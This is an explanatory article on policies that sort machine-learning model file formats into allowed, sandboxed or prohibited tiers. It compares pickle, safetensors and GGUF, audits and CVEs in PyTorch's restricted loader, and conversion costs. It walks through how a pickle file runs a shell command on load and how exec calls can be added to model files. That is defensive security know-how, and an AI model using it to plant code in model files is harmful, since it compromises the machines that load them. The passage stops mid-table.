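# Policies That Classify Model File Formats as Allowed, Sandboxed or Prohibited in Production

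## What a model file contains and what happens when it is loaded

A model format policy is an organisation's rule about which machine-learning file formats its production systems may load. One form of the rule classifies each format as allowed, sandboxed or prohibited. Organisations need such a rule because some model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions while it loads the file. Whoever made the file can then run commands on that machine before the model produces any output.

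Training a large model is expensive, so engineers download many models that other people have trained, often from public sites called hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a popular hub, hosts over 2.1 million models. It also cites earlier monitoring that found 91 malicious models there in three months.

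### Weights, structure, configuration and code

A very small model with two inputs and two outputs might have four weights, the numbers it learned in training, arranged in a two-by-two grid. Programmers call such an array a tensor, and a large language model has hundreds of tensors containing billions of numbers in total. The model's structure is the sequence of operations that use the tensors, such as multiplying the input by the grid, replacing negative results with zero, and passing the results to the next layer. Its configuration is the settings, such as the number of layers, and is usually stored in a short text file. Most of the code that does the arithmetic is in a library already on the machine, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, but a model's author can ship extra Python files with the weights.

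Language models also need a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments that the model works on, and a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into input text for the model. A model artifact is any file that a trained model needs to run, from the weights to the template.

Serialization writes an object in memory to a file, and deserialization, or loading, rebuilds the object from that file. The contents of the file vary widely. The definition in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) includes the model's structure, its weights and the state of the optimizer, which is needed only to resume training. PyTorch describes TorchScript, one of its formats, as a ZIP archive that contains readable Python files as well as tensors. A safetensors file holds only tensors and a few labels.

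### Code or data, whole model or weights

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano sorted the formats of five widely used frameworks by two properties. One is how the file represents the model. A code-based format contains instructions that the loader executes. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is the main example. A data-based format describes its content declaratively, using a format such as JSON (plain text made of names and values) or protobuf (a compact binary encoding).

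The other property is how much of the model the file holds. A self-contained format holds the whole model, including its structure, and a single load call restores it. Other formats hold only part of the model, nearly always the weights, so the user must first build an empty model from separate code and then load the weights into it. A data-based format that stores tensors and metadata, but no structure or code, is a weights-only format.

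The two properties vary independently. In the table below, the rows for PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow, ONNX and XGBoost follow Digregorio and colleagues. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies safetensors and GGUF as data-based formats.

| Format | Representation | What one load call restores |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, whole model | Code-based (pickle) | The whole model, if any custom classes are already on the machine |
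| PyTorch, weights only | Code-based (pickle) | Weights |
| Keras `.keras` | Data-based (JSON), with optional embedded Python bytecode | The whole model |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based (protobuf and raw data) | The whole model |
| ONNX, an exchange format between frameworks | Data-based (protobuf) | The whole model, built from a limited set of operations |
| XGBoost JSON | Data-based | The whole model, because the library fixes its structure |
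| safetensors | Data-based (JSON and raw data) | Weights |
| GGUF | Data-based (binary fields) | Weights and settings; the loading program supplies the structure |

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting switches on a restricted loader, which refuses any function or class outside an approved list. The name can be mistaken for a file format, but the loader still reads a pickle file.

If a model file omits the model's structure, the user must get it elsewhere. Digregorio and colleagues point out that a user who fetches the model's code from an unverified source faces the same danger again. The label "data-based" describes how a file is written and doesn't guarantee that the file is safe to load. A SavedModel file, for example, contains a graph of operations, which is a kind of program. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* rates the format as inherently more secure than pickle, while Digregorio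 and colleagues list it as open to arbitrary code execution by design. They also found flaws that let JSON-based model files run code.

### Loading a pickle, step by step

A pickle is "a program for a virtual pickle machine", as comments in Python's source code describe it, although it looks like stored data. The machine executes instructions, called opcodes, once each from first to last, with no loops, conditional tests or arithmetic. Its working memory consists of a stack, where an opcode can put an object on top or take the top one off, and a numbered list of objects that it will need again. When the machine reaches the STOP opcode, the object on top of the stack is the loaded object.

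Most opcodes put a number, a string or a list on the stack, or change what is already there. Others, such as GLOBAL and REDUCE, are dangerous. GLOBAL reads the names of a Python module and an object inside it, imports the object and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

The documentation of Python's *pickle* module includes a harmless example, a hand-written pickle 35 bytes long. SensePost, a security consultancy, traced the load one opcode at a time:

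| Bytes in the file | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system` | GLOBAL | Imports `os.system`, the function that runs a shell command | `os.system` |
| `(` | MARK | Puts down a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'` | STRING | Puts the text on the stack | `os.system`, marker, text |
| `t` | TUPLE | Bundles everything above the marker into an argument list | `os.system`, argument list |
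| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `os.system` with the text | `0` |
| `.` | STOP | Returns the top object and halts | empty |

Loading the file runs a shell command that prints "hello world" on the screen. The loader then returns 0, the command's exit status, as if it were the stored object. This is how the loader was designed to work, and it would run any other shell command in the same way.

Pickle calls functions during loading because it has dedicated opcodes only for basic Python objects. It stores classes and functions by name, without their code, so for other objects the file must include instructions for rebuilding them. A class can supply these instructions through a special method, `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file, and the loader makes the call.

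Ordinary PyTorch checkpoints depend on pickle's ability to call functions. According to PyTorch's documentation, a checkpoint since version 1.6 is by default a ZIP archive. The `data/` folder contains the raw numbers, and a pickle file named `data.pkl` contains everything else about the saved object. Loading even plain weights requires the unpickler to call PyTorch's functions for rebuilding tensors, so PyTorch's restricted loader includes those functions on its approved list. An unpickler that couldn't call any functions would block attacks that rely on such calls, but it would also fail to load legitimate checkpoints.

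Storing functions by name prevents an attacker from putting a new function into the file, but this gives little protection. Python's built-in function `exec` runs any text as Python code, and a pickle can hold both the name `exec` and the text. *Pickle Scanning*, a Hugging Face documentation page, demonstrates this by taking a pickle that holds one sentence and adding a call to `exec` in front. When the file is loaded, the added code prints its message, and then the original sentence is returned intact. If malicious code were added to a model file this way but showed no output, the victim would get a working model and have no reason to look further.

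Python's developers once tried to limit what REDUCE could call by requiring functions to be marked as safe, but they removed those checks in version 2.3. According to comments in the Python source, they had given up "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties, because nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee it and they saw no use that would justify the effort. The current Python documentation has a warning at the top: "Only unpickle data you trust."

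Pickle has nevertheless stayed in use. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of every age and the second only new ones, so the difference between them does not measure a decline over one year. The figures suggest that most new models use other formats, while many old pickle models remain in circulation.

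### Two layouts without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle, and outside auditors have since examined it. As the safetensors documentation sets out, a file has three parts:

- eight bytes that give the length of the header
- the header itself, in JSON, with each tensor's name, number type, shape, start offset and end offset
- the bytes of the tensors, one after another, to the end of the file.

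The source code of safetensors contains a complete miniature file with one tensor, named `test`, a two-by-two grid of 32-bit integers. Its size follows from its shape and number type:

2 × 2 numbers × 32 bits = 128 bits = 16 bytes

Offsets count from the beginning of the tensor bytes, not from the beginning of the file, and the end offset is the position just past the last byte, so the start offset is 0 and the end offset is 16. The header is `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`, which is 60 characters. The file is 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes, with the tensor in the last 16. The current writer pads headers with spaces to a multiple of eight, so it would produce a 64-byte header and an 88-byte file. A second tensor of the same size would run from offset 16 to offset 32.

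The reader does this arithmetic for every tensor and rejects the file if anything disagrees. Each tensor must start exactly where the previous one ended, and its length must match its shape and number type. The header may not exceed 100 million bytes. The last tensor must end at the last byte of the file, so the reader would reject the miniature file if it had one extra byte at the end, making 85 where the header implies 84. These rules leave no gap between or after the tensors where an attacker could hide anything, and the reader has no opcode that could call hidden code. The checks do not examine the values of the weights, so a model trained to misbehave still passes them.

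GGUF dates from August 2023 and comes from ggml, a software library for running models. Its designers wanted one file with everything a user needs, so it holds more than a safetensors file does: settings, usually the tokenizer's vocabulary, and often the chat template. The file gives the model's structure only as a name, such as `llama`, so the loading program must already have code for that structure.

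The specification puts five parts in a fixed order. Suppose a file holds the same two-by-two tensor and a single metadata entry, the required name of the architecture. A program that actually ran the model would need more settings than that, but the sizes work out as follows:

| Part | Content | Size in bytes | Position in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The letters `GGUF`, the version, the number of tensors, the number of metadata entries | 24 | 0 to 24 |
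| Metadata | `general.architecture` = `llama` | 45 | 24 to 69 |
| Tensor table | Name, dimensions, number type and start offset of `test` | 44 | 69 to 113 |
| Padding | Zeros | 15 | 113 to 128 |
| Weights | The four integers | 16 | 128 to 144 |

The padding ensures that every tensor starts at a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the metadata sets another value. This alignment helps a program map the file straight into memory instead of copying it. The table gives the tensor `test` a start offset of 0 but no end offset, so the loader calculates the end, 16, from the shape and number type. A second tensor would start at offset 32, after 16 bytes of padding. GGUF requires these gaps between tensors, which safetensors forbids, so a checking tool written for one format would give wrong results for the other.

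Loading either kind of file consists of reading lengths, names and numbers. Neither format has pickle's built-in instruction to import a function and call it. An attacker could still exploit a programming error in the loader, as in any software that reads untrusted files.

### The three tiers

An allowed artifact may load in an ordinary production process, with whatever access that process has to customer data, passwords and the network.

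Engineers may load a sandboxed artifact only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach if loading the file runs it. The sandbox could be a disposable virtual machine with no passwords and no internet access. They can test the model there, or copy its weights into an allowed format and take only the new file out.

Production systems are not allowed to load a prohibited artifact, even in isolation. A team that wants the model has to find it in another format or do without it.

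Practitioners disagree about what should decide a model file's tier. The simplest basis is its format. Kellas and colleagues tie a format's security to how much its operations can express, and safetensors and pickle are at opposite extremes on that measure. Other practitioners would inspect each file. Tools can list a pickle's opcodes without running them, so an organisation could allow pickles whose imports look ordinary. However, Kellas and colleagues found that existing scanners both miss malicious models and flag harmless ones.

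Digregorio and colleagues found that the choice of file format cannot guarantee safe loading. If so, it may be sensible to isolate every load, whatever the file. The file's origin also matters. Python's documentation suggests using cryptographic signatures to show that nobody has tampered with a pickle. Hugging Face recommends signed uploads from people the user trusts, but warns that a signature establishes where a file came from, not that it is safe.

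These criteria can give different verdicts on the same file. A pickle that a company's own researchers saved yesterday would be prohibited under a rule about formats but allowed under a rule about origin. A scanner might pass it or might flag an unusual import, and an engineer who relies on isolation would load it in a sandbox without deciding whether it is safe.

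## The view that production should accept only weights-only formats

Under the strictest format rule, production systems load weights-only files such as safetensors and nothing else. A company that adopts it prohibits pickle files regardless of who made them or what a scanner finds. The rule also excludes harmless models, and most of the disagreement over it is about how many.

### The case for a ban

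Safetensors files can't import and call functions as pickle files can, so an attacker who controls every byte of one still can't make the program that loads it run a command without finding a bug in that program. Most known attacks depend on this ability of pickle. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and they know of no dangerous operations in safetensors or GGUF.

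A ban also spares engineers from judging whether a particular file is malicious. In a 2023 statement, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the research group EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI concede that for existing PyTorch files "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files". Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan verdicts on 8,859 pickle files in recent, popular repositories. The scans rated 5,840 files "safe", 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution", so someone still had to decide on a third of them. Attackers also gain nothing from knowing that a ban is in place.

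A program can enforce the ban without a list of dangerous functions. It reads the first eight bytes as a length, parses that many bytes as JSON, and checks that the tensors exactly fill the rest of the file. The company should write the rule to accept files that parse as safetensors, not to reject files that look like pickle. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, recognised pickle files by their first byte, which is hexadecimal 80 in modern pickles. The 35-byte example in Python's documentation begins with the letter `c`, so that test would miss it. File names are also unreliable. Qin and colleagues found that 580 of the 1,266 files that had a typical pickle extension but no valid scan verdict did not need pickle.

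Google's open-source security team comes close to this position. *The New Frontier of Security* (Google, 2025) recommends safetensors to developers who share only weights, and GGUF to those who also share metadata. It describes pickle and TensorFlow's SavedModel as designed to include arbitrary code. Safetensors co-maintainer Luc Georges and Hugging Face's Lysandre Debut call for "a safe serialization format everywhere by default" in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

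Neither statement calls for a ban. Google is advising people who publish models, and it recommends signatures whatever the format, while a default still allows exceptions. A production ban applies the same preference to people who load models and removes the exceptions.

### The 2023 audit

If production loads only safetensors files, its security at load time depends on the programs that read them. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in other data-based formats, but these are weak evidence about safetensors either way, because they studied only methods in the frameworks' official documentation and safetensors was not among them. The best evidence on safetensors is a 2023 audit.

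Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits, a security firm, to assess the safetensors library. Two consultants worked on the assessment during the week of 20 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of which was of high severity or let a safetensors file run code.

| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
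|---|---|---|
| No check that the last tensor ends where the file ends | Medium | Reader rejects extra data |
| Calculation of tensor sizes can overflow | Medium | Overflow check |
| Few tests with hostile input | Medium | More tests |
| No check on requests for part of a tensor | Low | Check against the tensor's shape |
| Unclear rules for the JSON header | Low | Better documentation |
| Python dependencies without fixed versions | Low | Version limits |
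| Conversion script loads pickles without restriction | Undetermined | Warning and confirmation prompt |
| Reader accepts tensors of size zero | Informational | None, because PyTorch produces such tensors |
| Writer could crash on malformed metadata | Informational | Removal of the unchecked step |
| No check for infinite or undefined values | Informational | Documentation |

The first finding matters most for a format rule. The safetensors reader checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended, but it ignored anything after the last tensor, so anyone could append a second file. A safetensors reader starts at the front of a file, while a ZIP reader looks for its index at the back, so one file could be both a valid safetensors model and a valid ZIP archive. Keras stores its models as ZIP archives, and the auditors built a file that one program would load as a safetensors model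 and another would load as a different model in Keras format. To demonstrate the problem, they also made their report a PDF that opens as a ZIP archive containing four such files.

A company's check could correctly classify a file like this as safetensors and then pass it to a program that loaded it as Keras. Within weeks, Hugging Face changed the safetensors reader to reject any file with data after the last tensor. This stopped attackers from hiding data there, but they still do so in GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a Windows trojan hidden this way.

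The JSON finding was that parsers differently handle a header that lists the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's reader rejects the header, Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the second entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. An attacker could use this difference to make one file load different weights in two programs.

Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine of the ten findings as resolved when they reviewed the fixes in April 2023. But for three of the nine, the remedy was documentation or a warning, which can't stop a third-party parser from handling duplicate names differently. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON with a binary header and adding a signature and version number at the start of the file, but safetensors files still begin with the length of a JSON header.

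### Flaws and governance since the audit

The security company Snyk keeps a database of known flaws in software packages, which lists none in the *safetensors* package itself for releases up to April 2026. Two individual reports from 2026 are less reassuring, and both concern the arithmetic that the auditors had criticised.

*Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a bug in an independent safetensors reader written in C++. The reader multiplies a tensor's dimensions without checking whether the product is too large for the computer's number type. The result can wrap round to a small number, so an impossibly large tensor passes as a tiny one. A program that trusts the stated dimensions then writes past the end of its buffer. The researcher demonstrated this memory error but not code execution, which such errors can sometimes allow.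 Hugging Face's reader rejects the file because it has checked for overflow since the audit.

The other report, *safetensors-poc*, is a May 2026 bug-bounty submission about the official library. It describes a crash caused by a similar unchecked multiplication in one function of a development version.

Both bugs are less dependable for an attacker than pickle's instruction to call a function. But they show that the term "safetensors" is too loose for a policy, because a file that is harmless in one reader can corrupt memory in another. A company that bans pickle needs to specify which readers its systems may use, and keep them up to date.

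In April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. (*PyTorch's Safetensors* page dates the contribution itself to March.) According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now controls the trademark, repository and governance, while Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the project day to day. For a company about to require safetensors, this lowers the risk that a single supplier will change or abandon the format.

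According to the same announcement, the maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may save models as safetensors. This could matter more for a ban, since PyTorch's ordinary save command produces most new pickle checkpoints. If that command wrote safetensors instead, authors would comply with the ban without needing to know about it.

### What conversion keeps and loses

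A company that bans pickle can still use many pickle models by converting them first. Conversion copies each tensor's name, number type, shape and values into a safetensors file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the format also allows a single JSON object of metadata. That object can hold short facts, such as a version number, as text. Everything else in the checkpoint is lost unless the company stores it elsewhere.

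Dahlgren and colleagues audited a conversion script that loads the whole pickle, looks for an entry called `state_dict` (PyTorch's table of tensor names and tensors), and discards everything else if it finds one. Loading the pickle runs any malicious code in it, so conversion should run in a sandbox.

The discarded parts usually include the optimizer's state. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, so the four-weight model from the previous section would have eight. A production server does not use them. A team that wants to resume training could save the averages, which are also tensors, in a second safetensors file and the optimizer's settings in a JSON file.

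Training software often keeps data other than the weights in pickle files, even when the weights are in safetensors. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which loaded a file called `rng_state.pth` without restriction. The file stores the state of the random number generator so that training can resume exactly where it stopped. On older versions of PyTorch, an attacker who supplied that one file could run code on the machine whatever format the weights were in, so a ban that covers only the main weights file would not prevent this attack.

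Custom objects are harder to replace. A pickle can rebuild an object of any Python class installed on the machine, including the object's settings. Qin and colleagues give the example of YOLO models, which detect objects in images. The pickles for these models call custom functions to rebuild parts such as the detection head, which produces the final boxes and labels. Converting such a model to a weights-only format keeps the numbers inside the detection head but loses the instructions for assembling it.

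Shared tensors cause a subtler problem. Many language models use one large grid of numbers twice, once to turn input fragments into numbers and again to choose the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, 1,000 numbers for each and two bytes per number, the grid takes up:

50,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes = 100 million bytes = 100 MB

When a model uses the same 200 MB tensor in two places, a PyTorch checkpoint stores it once and refers to it under two names. In safetensors, every tensor must start where the previous one ended, so two names can't share the same bytes. The converter can write the tensor twice, which adds 200 MB to the file, or write it under one name and rely on the loading code to reconnect the other. If the loading code doesn't reconnect it, part of the model keeps its initial values and the model's output is wrong.

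The converted file also needs separate code that defines the model's structure. Libraries such as Transformers already include this code for common designs, and little changes. An unusual design may need the model author's own Python files, which brings back the danger of running untrusted code.

### How much a ban would break

The main objection to a ban is that too many useful models exist only as pickles. In the most detailed attempt to count them, Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads at ten points from January 2023 to March 2025. They used two existing datasets for 2023 and collected the later data themselves. The number of these repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661, and 44.9% contained a pickle model in the last measurement.

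A ban on pickle does not affect all of those downloads equally. Each month, users downloaded repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions 1.7 billion times, and repositories with only pickle models more than 400 million times. About four-fifths of these downloads were therefore from repositories that already had a safetensors version, which users could choose instead under a ban.

The remaining fifth, available only as pickle, is still a serious obstacle. It included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Its size is less certain, because Kellas and colleagues put it at 21% of models but also count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of 16,661. They found that downloads of pickle models were still rising, and expected the format to remain a risk for several years.

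Qin and colleagues published a much lower figure, 9.3%, in October 2026. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories. The most popular came from OpenAI, with 7.2 million downloads a month, and others came from NVIDIA and IBM.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories examined | 16,661 (last measurement) | 10,023 |
| When their owners created them | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
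| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Evidence that a file is a pickle | File extension | File extension, then a scan verdict or a test |
| Share with pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% |

No repository can appear in both counts, because the later one starts after the earlier one ends, and the two shares can differ widely for a long time. Suppose a hub has 10,000 popular older repositories, half of them with pickle files, and gains 5,000 new ones, of which 9.3% have pickle files. The share across the whole hub is then:

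(5,000 + 465) ÷ 15,000 = 36%

The difference in method probably explains little of the gap. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files that had suspicious extensions and removed only 580 after closer checks.

For a company considering a ban, the newer figure is the better guide to models it has yet to adopt, and the older one to models it may already be running. A ban would leave at least nine in ten popular new repositories unaffected. Some of the other 929 may also offer a safetensors version, since the 9.3% includes every repository with any pickle file. A ban would therefore mostly affect older models, and converting them is the obvious remedy.

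### Why authors have been slow to convert

Hugging Face made conversion to safetensors easy with an online tool. Anyone can give it the address of a public repository, and it converts the weights and sends the owner a request to add the new file. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of those came from accepting the tool's requests.

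Across 35,094 repositories, owners had merged only 13.9% of the tool's requests, and 83.5% were still open. The merged share rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. By contrast, 93% of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff were merged.

Casey and colleagues suggest that developers either distrust the tool or don't want to use it. The evidence for the developers' reasons is thin, since only 27 requests had two or more comments from human developers. In those discussions, developers mostly wanted to check that the converted file worked. Some reported files that crashed on loading, or models that performed worse after conversion. One found that the converted file behaved like the ordinary model instead of the refined version. In one of Hugging Face's own repositories, a commenter gave shared tensors as a reason to check carefully. Another developer thought safetensors was mainly for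 faster loading and less for protection from attack.

However, an unanswered request doesn't show distrust, because strangers can trigger these requests and many owners may never have looked at them. The reports of worse performance deserve more attention. Casey and colleagues raise the possibility that the format itself damages weights, but that seems unlikely, because a safetensors file holds the same numbers byte for byte. A mishandled shared tensor would produce the same symptoms, as would taking the wrong set of weights from a checkpoint that contains several. An engineer can find out whether conversion changed a given model by comparing every tensor before and after, then running both versions on the same inputs.

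A company can also convert a model once without the author's consent, test it, and keep the result in its own store. However, 98.7% of the repositories that adopted safetensors kept the old pickle file as well. The Transformers library prefers the safetensors file when both are present, but a different program, or an engineer who copies the whole repository, could still load the pickle. The ban therefore has to apply to the files that reach production, and a model doesn't comply just because its repository offers safetensors.

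### What would show that a full ban is affordable

Neither survey measures how a ban would affect a particular company, because both count popular public repositories and a company may depend on a few obscure ones. An inventory of the models the company actually runs would be more useful. For each pickle, the company would record whether a safetensors version exists, whether a converted copy gives the same outputs, and how many hours the work took. Whether to adopt the ban depends on how many models fail conversion and have no acceptable substitute.

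Public data gives only a rough idea of how many models would fail to convert to weights-only formats. In a sample of 1,426 pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had a model that calls functions outside the approved list of PyTorch's restricted loader. Such models contain more than plain tensors, so they are the most likely to fail. Some would still convert, and some models that call only approved functions might fail for other reasons. Nobody appears to have tried converting a large sample and published the failure rate, which would be the most informative study for this debate.

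Traditional machine-learning models are the hardest case for a weights-only rule. As Unit 42 points out, the popular library scikit-learn saves its models as pickle files or as joblib files, which also use pickle. A linear model with ten inputs is only eleven numbers, and a few lines of code could rebuild it from a safetensors file. But a typical model used in business might fill in missing values, turn postcodes into categories, rescale incomes, and then run several hundred decision trees. The order of these steps and the shape of each tree are also part of the model. A weights-only file has no place for them, so the company would have to write and maintain its own code to restore them.

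These models also rarely appear in the surveys. Qin and colleagues did look for joblib files, but companies usually train such models on their own customers' data and have no reason to publish them. A bank could find that most of its credit-scoring models are pickles even though every language model it runs is already in safetensors.

For such a company, banning code-based formats is different from banning everything except weights-only formats. ONNX is data-based and can store a whole model, including the steps and the trees, but it is not weights-only. Kellas and colleagues note that attackers could abuse some of its operations in particular settings, although they know of no real attacks. If the company accepts that smaller risk and allows ONNX, it may be able to stop using pickle entirely, whereas if it insists on weights-only files, it will probably have to exempt scikit-learn.

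A trial could show whether a company can ban pickle without losing systems it relies on. Traditional models are often quick to retrain, and the company usually still has the data, so it could retrain each one, export it to ONNX, and compare its predictions with those of the old pickle on a year of past cases. If nearly all of them agree, a ban is practical. If many fail, or rely on steps that ONNX cannot express, a ban would shut down working systems to block files that the company's own staff had made.

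## The view that pickle files can be admitted after inspection or through a restricted loader

If a complete ban on pickle files is impractical, a company can allow them and either scan each file before anyone loads it or use a restricted loader. The argument for allowing them is that many useful models exist only as pickles and most pickles are harmless.

Qin and colleagues inspected 706 pickle files from popular new Hugging Face repositories by hand, including all 21 that Hugging Face's scan had rated "unsafe", and found no malicious behaviour. Attackers may prefer obscure repositories, so the result doesn't extend to the whole hub. But if a company that uses mostly well-known models banned pickle, nearly all the files it blocked would be benign. Unit 42 adds that most popular machine-learning libraries document the dangers of pickle and "provide mature mitigations" by default.

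Scanners and restricted loaders fail in different ways. A scanner judges the whole file before an ordinary loader runs its contents, so if the scanner passes a malicious file, nothing stops the code from running. A restricted loader instead checks each function name during loading and stops if the name isn't on its list.

### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Kellas and colleagues knew of only one restricted loader for pickle models before they built their own, PyTorch's weights-only mode. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this mode can't import anything new while it reads a file. When it reads the 35-byte pickle from Python's documentation, which contains an instruction to import `os.system`, the loader looks for that name in a fixed table, doesn't find it, and stops with an error.

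Qin and colleagues extracted the table from PyTorch 2.13:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Python types | `OrderedDict`, `Counter`, `set`, `bytearray`, `complex` |
| Number types, shapes and devices | `torch.float16`, `torch.Size`, `torch.device` |
| Tensors, parameters and the storage behind them | `torch.Tensor`, `Parameter`, `FloatStorage` |
| Thirteen functions that rebuild tensors and parameters | `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, `_rebuild_parameter` |
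| Helpers | `_codecs.encode`, `_get_layout` |

Ordinary numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries need no entry in the table because pickle has dedicated opcodes for them. The table covers a file of plain weights and very little else.

PyTorch first offered weights-only mode as an option that was off by default, according to the change note *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*. Version 2.6 turned it on by default, but calling code can still override the default, and some libraries turn the mode off. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a library for analysing text. Its models need functions that the mode doesn't allow, so flair's own loading command disables the protection, and a user who never changes the setting still gets an unrestricted load. An administrator can prevent this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which imposes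 weights-only mode on every `torch.load` call.

Kellas and colleagues examined a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), a model would not load in weights-only mode, and users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The other 84.6% would load with no conversion and no exemption, so weights-only mode would admit most of the popular models that a ban on pickle would exclude.

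Only 36 functions and classes, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, caused all the refusals. In a typical case, described in the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, PyTorch refused to load a user's model because it used a NumPy function for rebuilding arrays. The error message listed two remedies: adding the function to the approved list, or switching off weights-only mode. Loading the file with that mode off "will likely succeed" but could let it run any code.

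An engineer with a deadline may well switch off weights-only mode. PyTorch itself recommends doing so for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object, but only if the user trusts the source. A company that relies on this mode therefore has to decide who may disable it, or engineers who get an error when loading a file will in effect decide for themselves.

Adding a function to the list is safer than switching the mode off, but the file then supplies its arguments. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches any named part of an object, so a file that may call it can reach functions that nobody approved. A reviewer has to consider everything a function could do with hostile arguments, not just what it does in the model under review. NVIDIA limits the problem by using a separate loader, in *core.safe_globals*, just for the extra data that accompanies weights in a compact number format. This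 loader accepts only plain containers, numbers and PyTorch's tensor types.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

In April 2025 the security researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a malicious file could run commands even when loaded in PyTorch's weights-only mode. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Zhou notes in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that people had been using the mode because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

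The cause was an old file layout, in which PyTorch packed checkpoints in tar archives. The code for reading those archives had no restricted version, and Alexander Lent explains in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025) that PyTorch loaded such files without restrictions. Version 2.6, which made weights-only mode the default, also fixed this flaw by adding a check that prevents the unrestricted load.

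A different flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* says the loader did not properly check some opcodes or the stated details of stored tensors, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and might then run code. This attack is less dependable than a direct call to `os.system`, but the advisory still rates it 8.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists version 2.10.0 as the fix. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers at Black Hat Asia 2026 also got past the setting with TorchScript files, which reached another memory flaw.

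Upgrading fixes flaws like these but cannot remove pickle's ability to call functions. A policy that admits pickles through weights-only mode therefore needs a minimum PyTorch version, and "2.6 or later" is already out of date. Debian's "trixie" release supplied PyTorch 2.6.0, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists that package as vulnerable. A server running it has the safer default and the fix for the 2025 flaw, but is still vulnerable to the 2026 one.

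PyTorch's developers have become more cautious about what they promise for weights-only mode. In October 2025 they added its limits to the documentation. The mode doesn't stop a file from exhausting the machine's memory or processor. Memory corruption "might still be possible", and a file can load without error but produce an odd tensor that causes damage when the user's code later relies on it.

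### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

PyTorch uses one list of allowed functions for every model, so the list has to leave out functions that only some models need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a restricted loader that works out a separate list for each library. They reasoned that a benign pickle calls functions only to rebuild an object of a known class, and that the library's source code defines that class. Analyzing the source code can therefore predict which functions the file needs before anyone opens it.

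The analysis produces two lists. One contains the classes and functions that a file may import, and the other, a subset of it, contains those it may call as functions. Suppose a library defines a class `Model`, whose `weights` attribute is an object of the class `Tensor`. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, which tells pickle to rebuild it by calling `read_weights_to_tensor` with a file name. PickleBall starts with `Model` and works through the classes it finds:

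| Class examined | What the source code says | Added to the import list | Added to the call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No `__reduce__` method; one attribute, of class `Tensor` | `Model` | Nothing |
| `Tensor` | `__reduce__` returns `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` |

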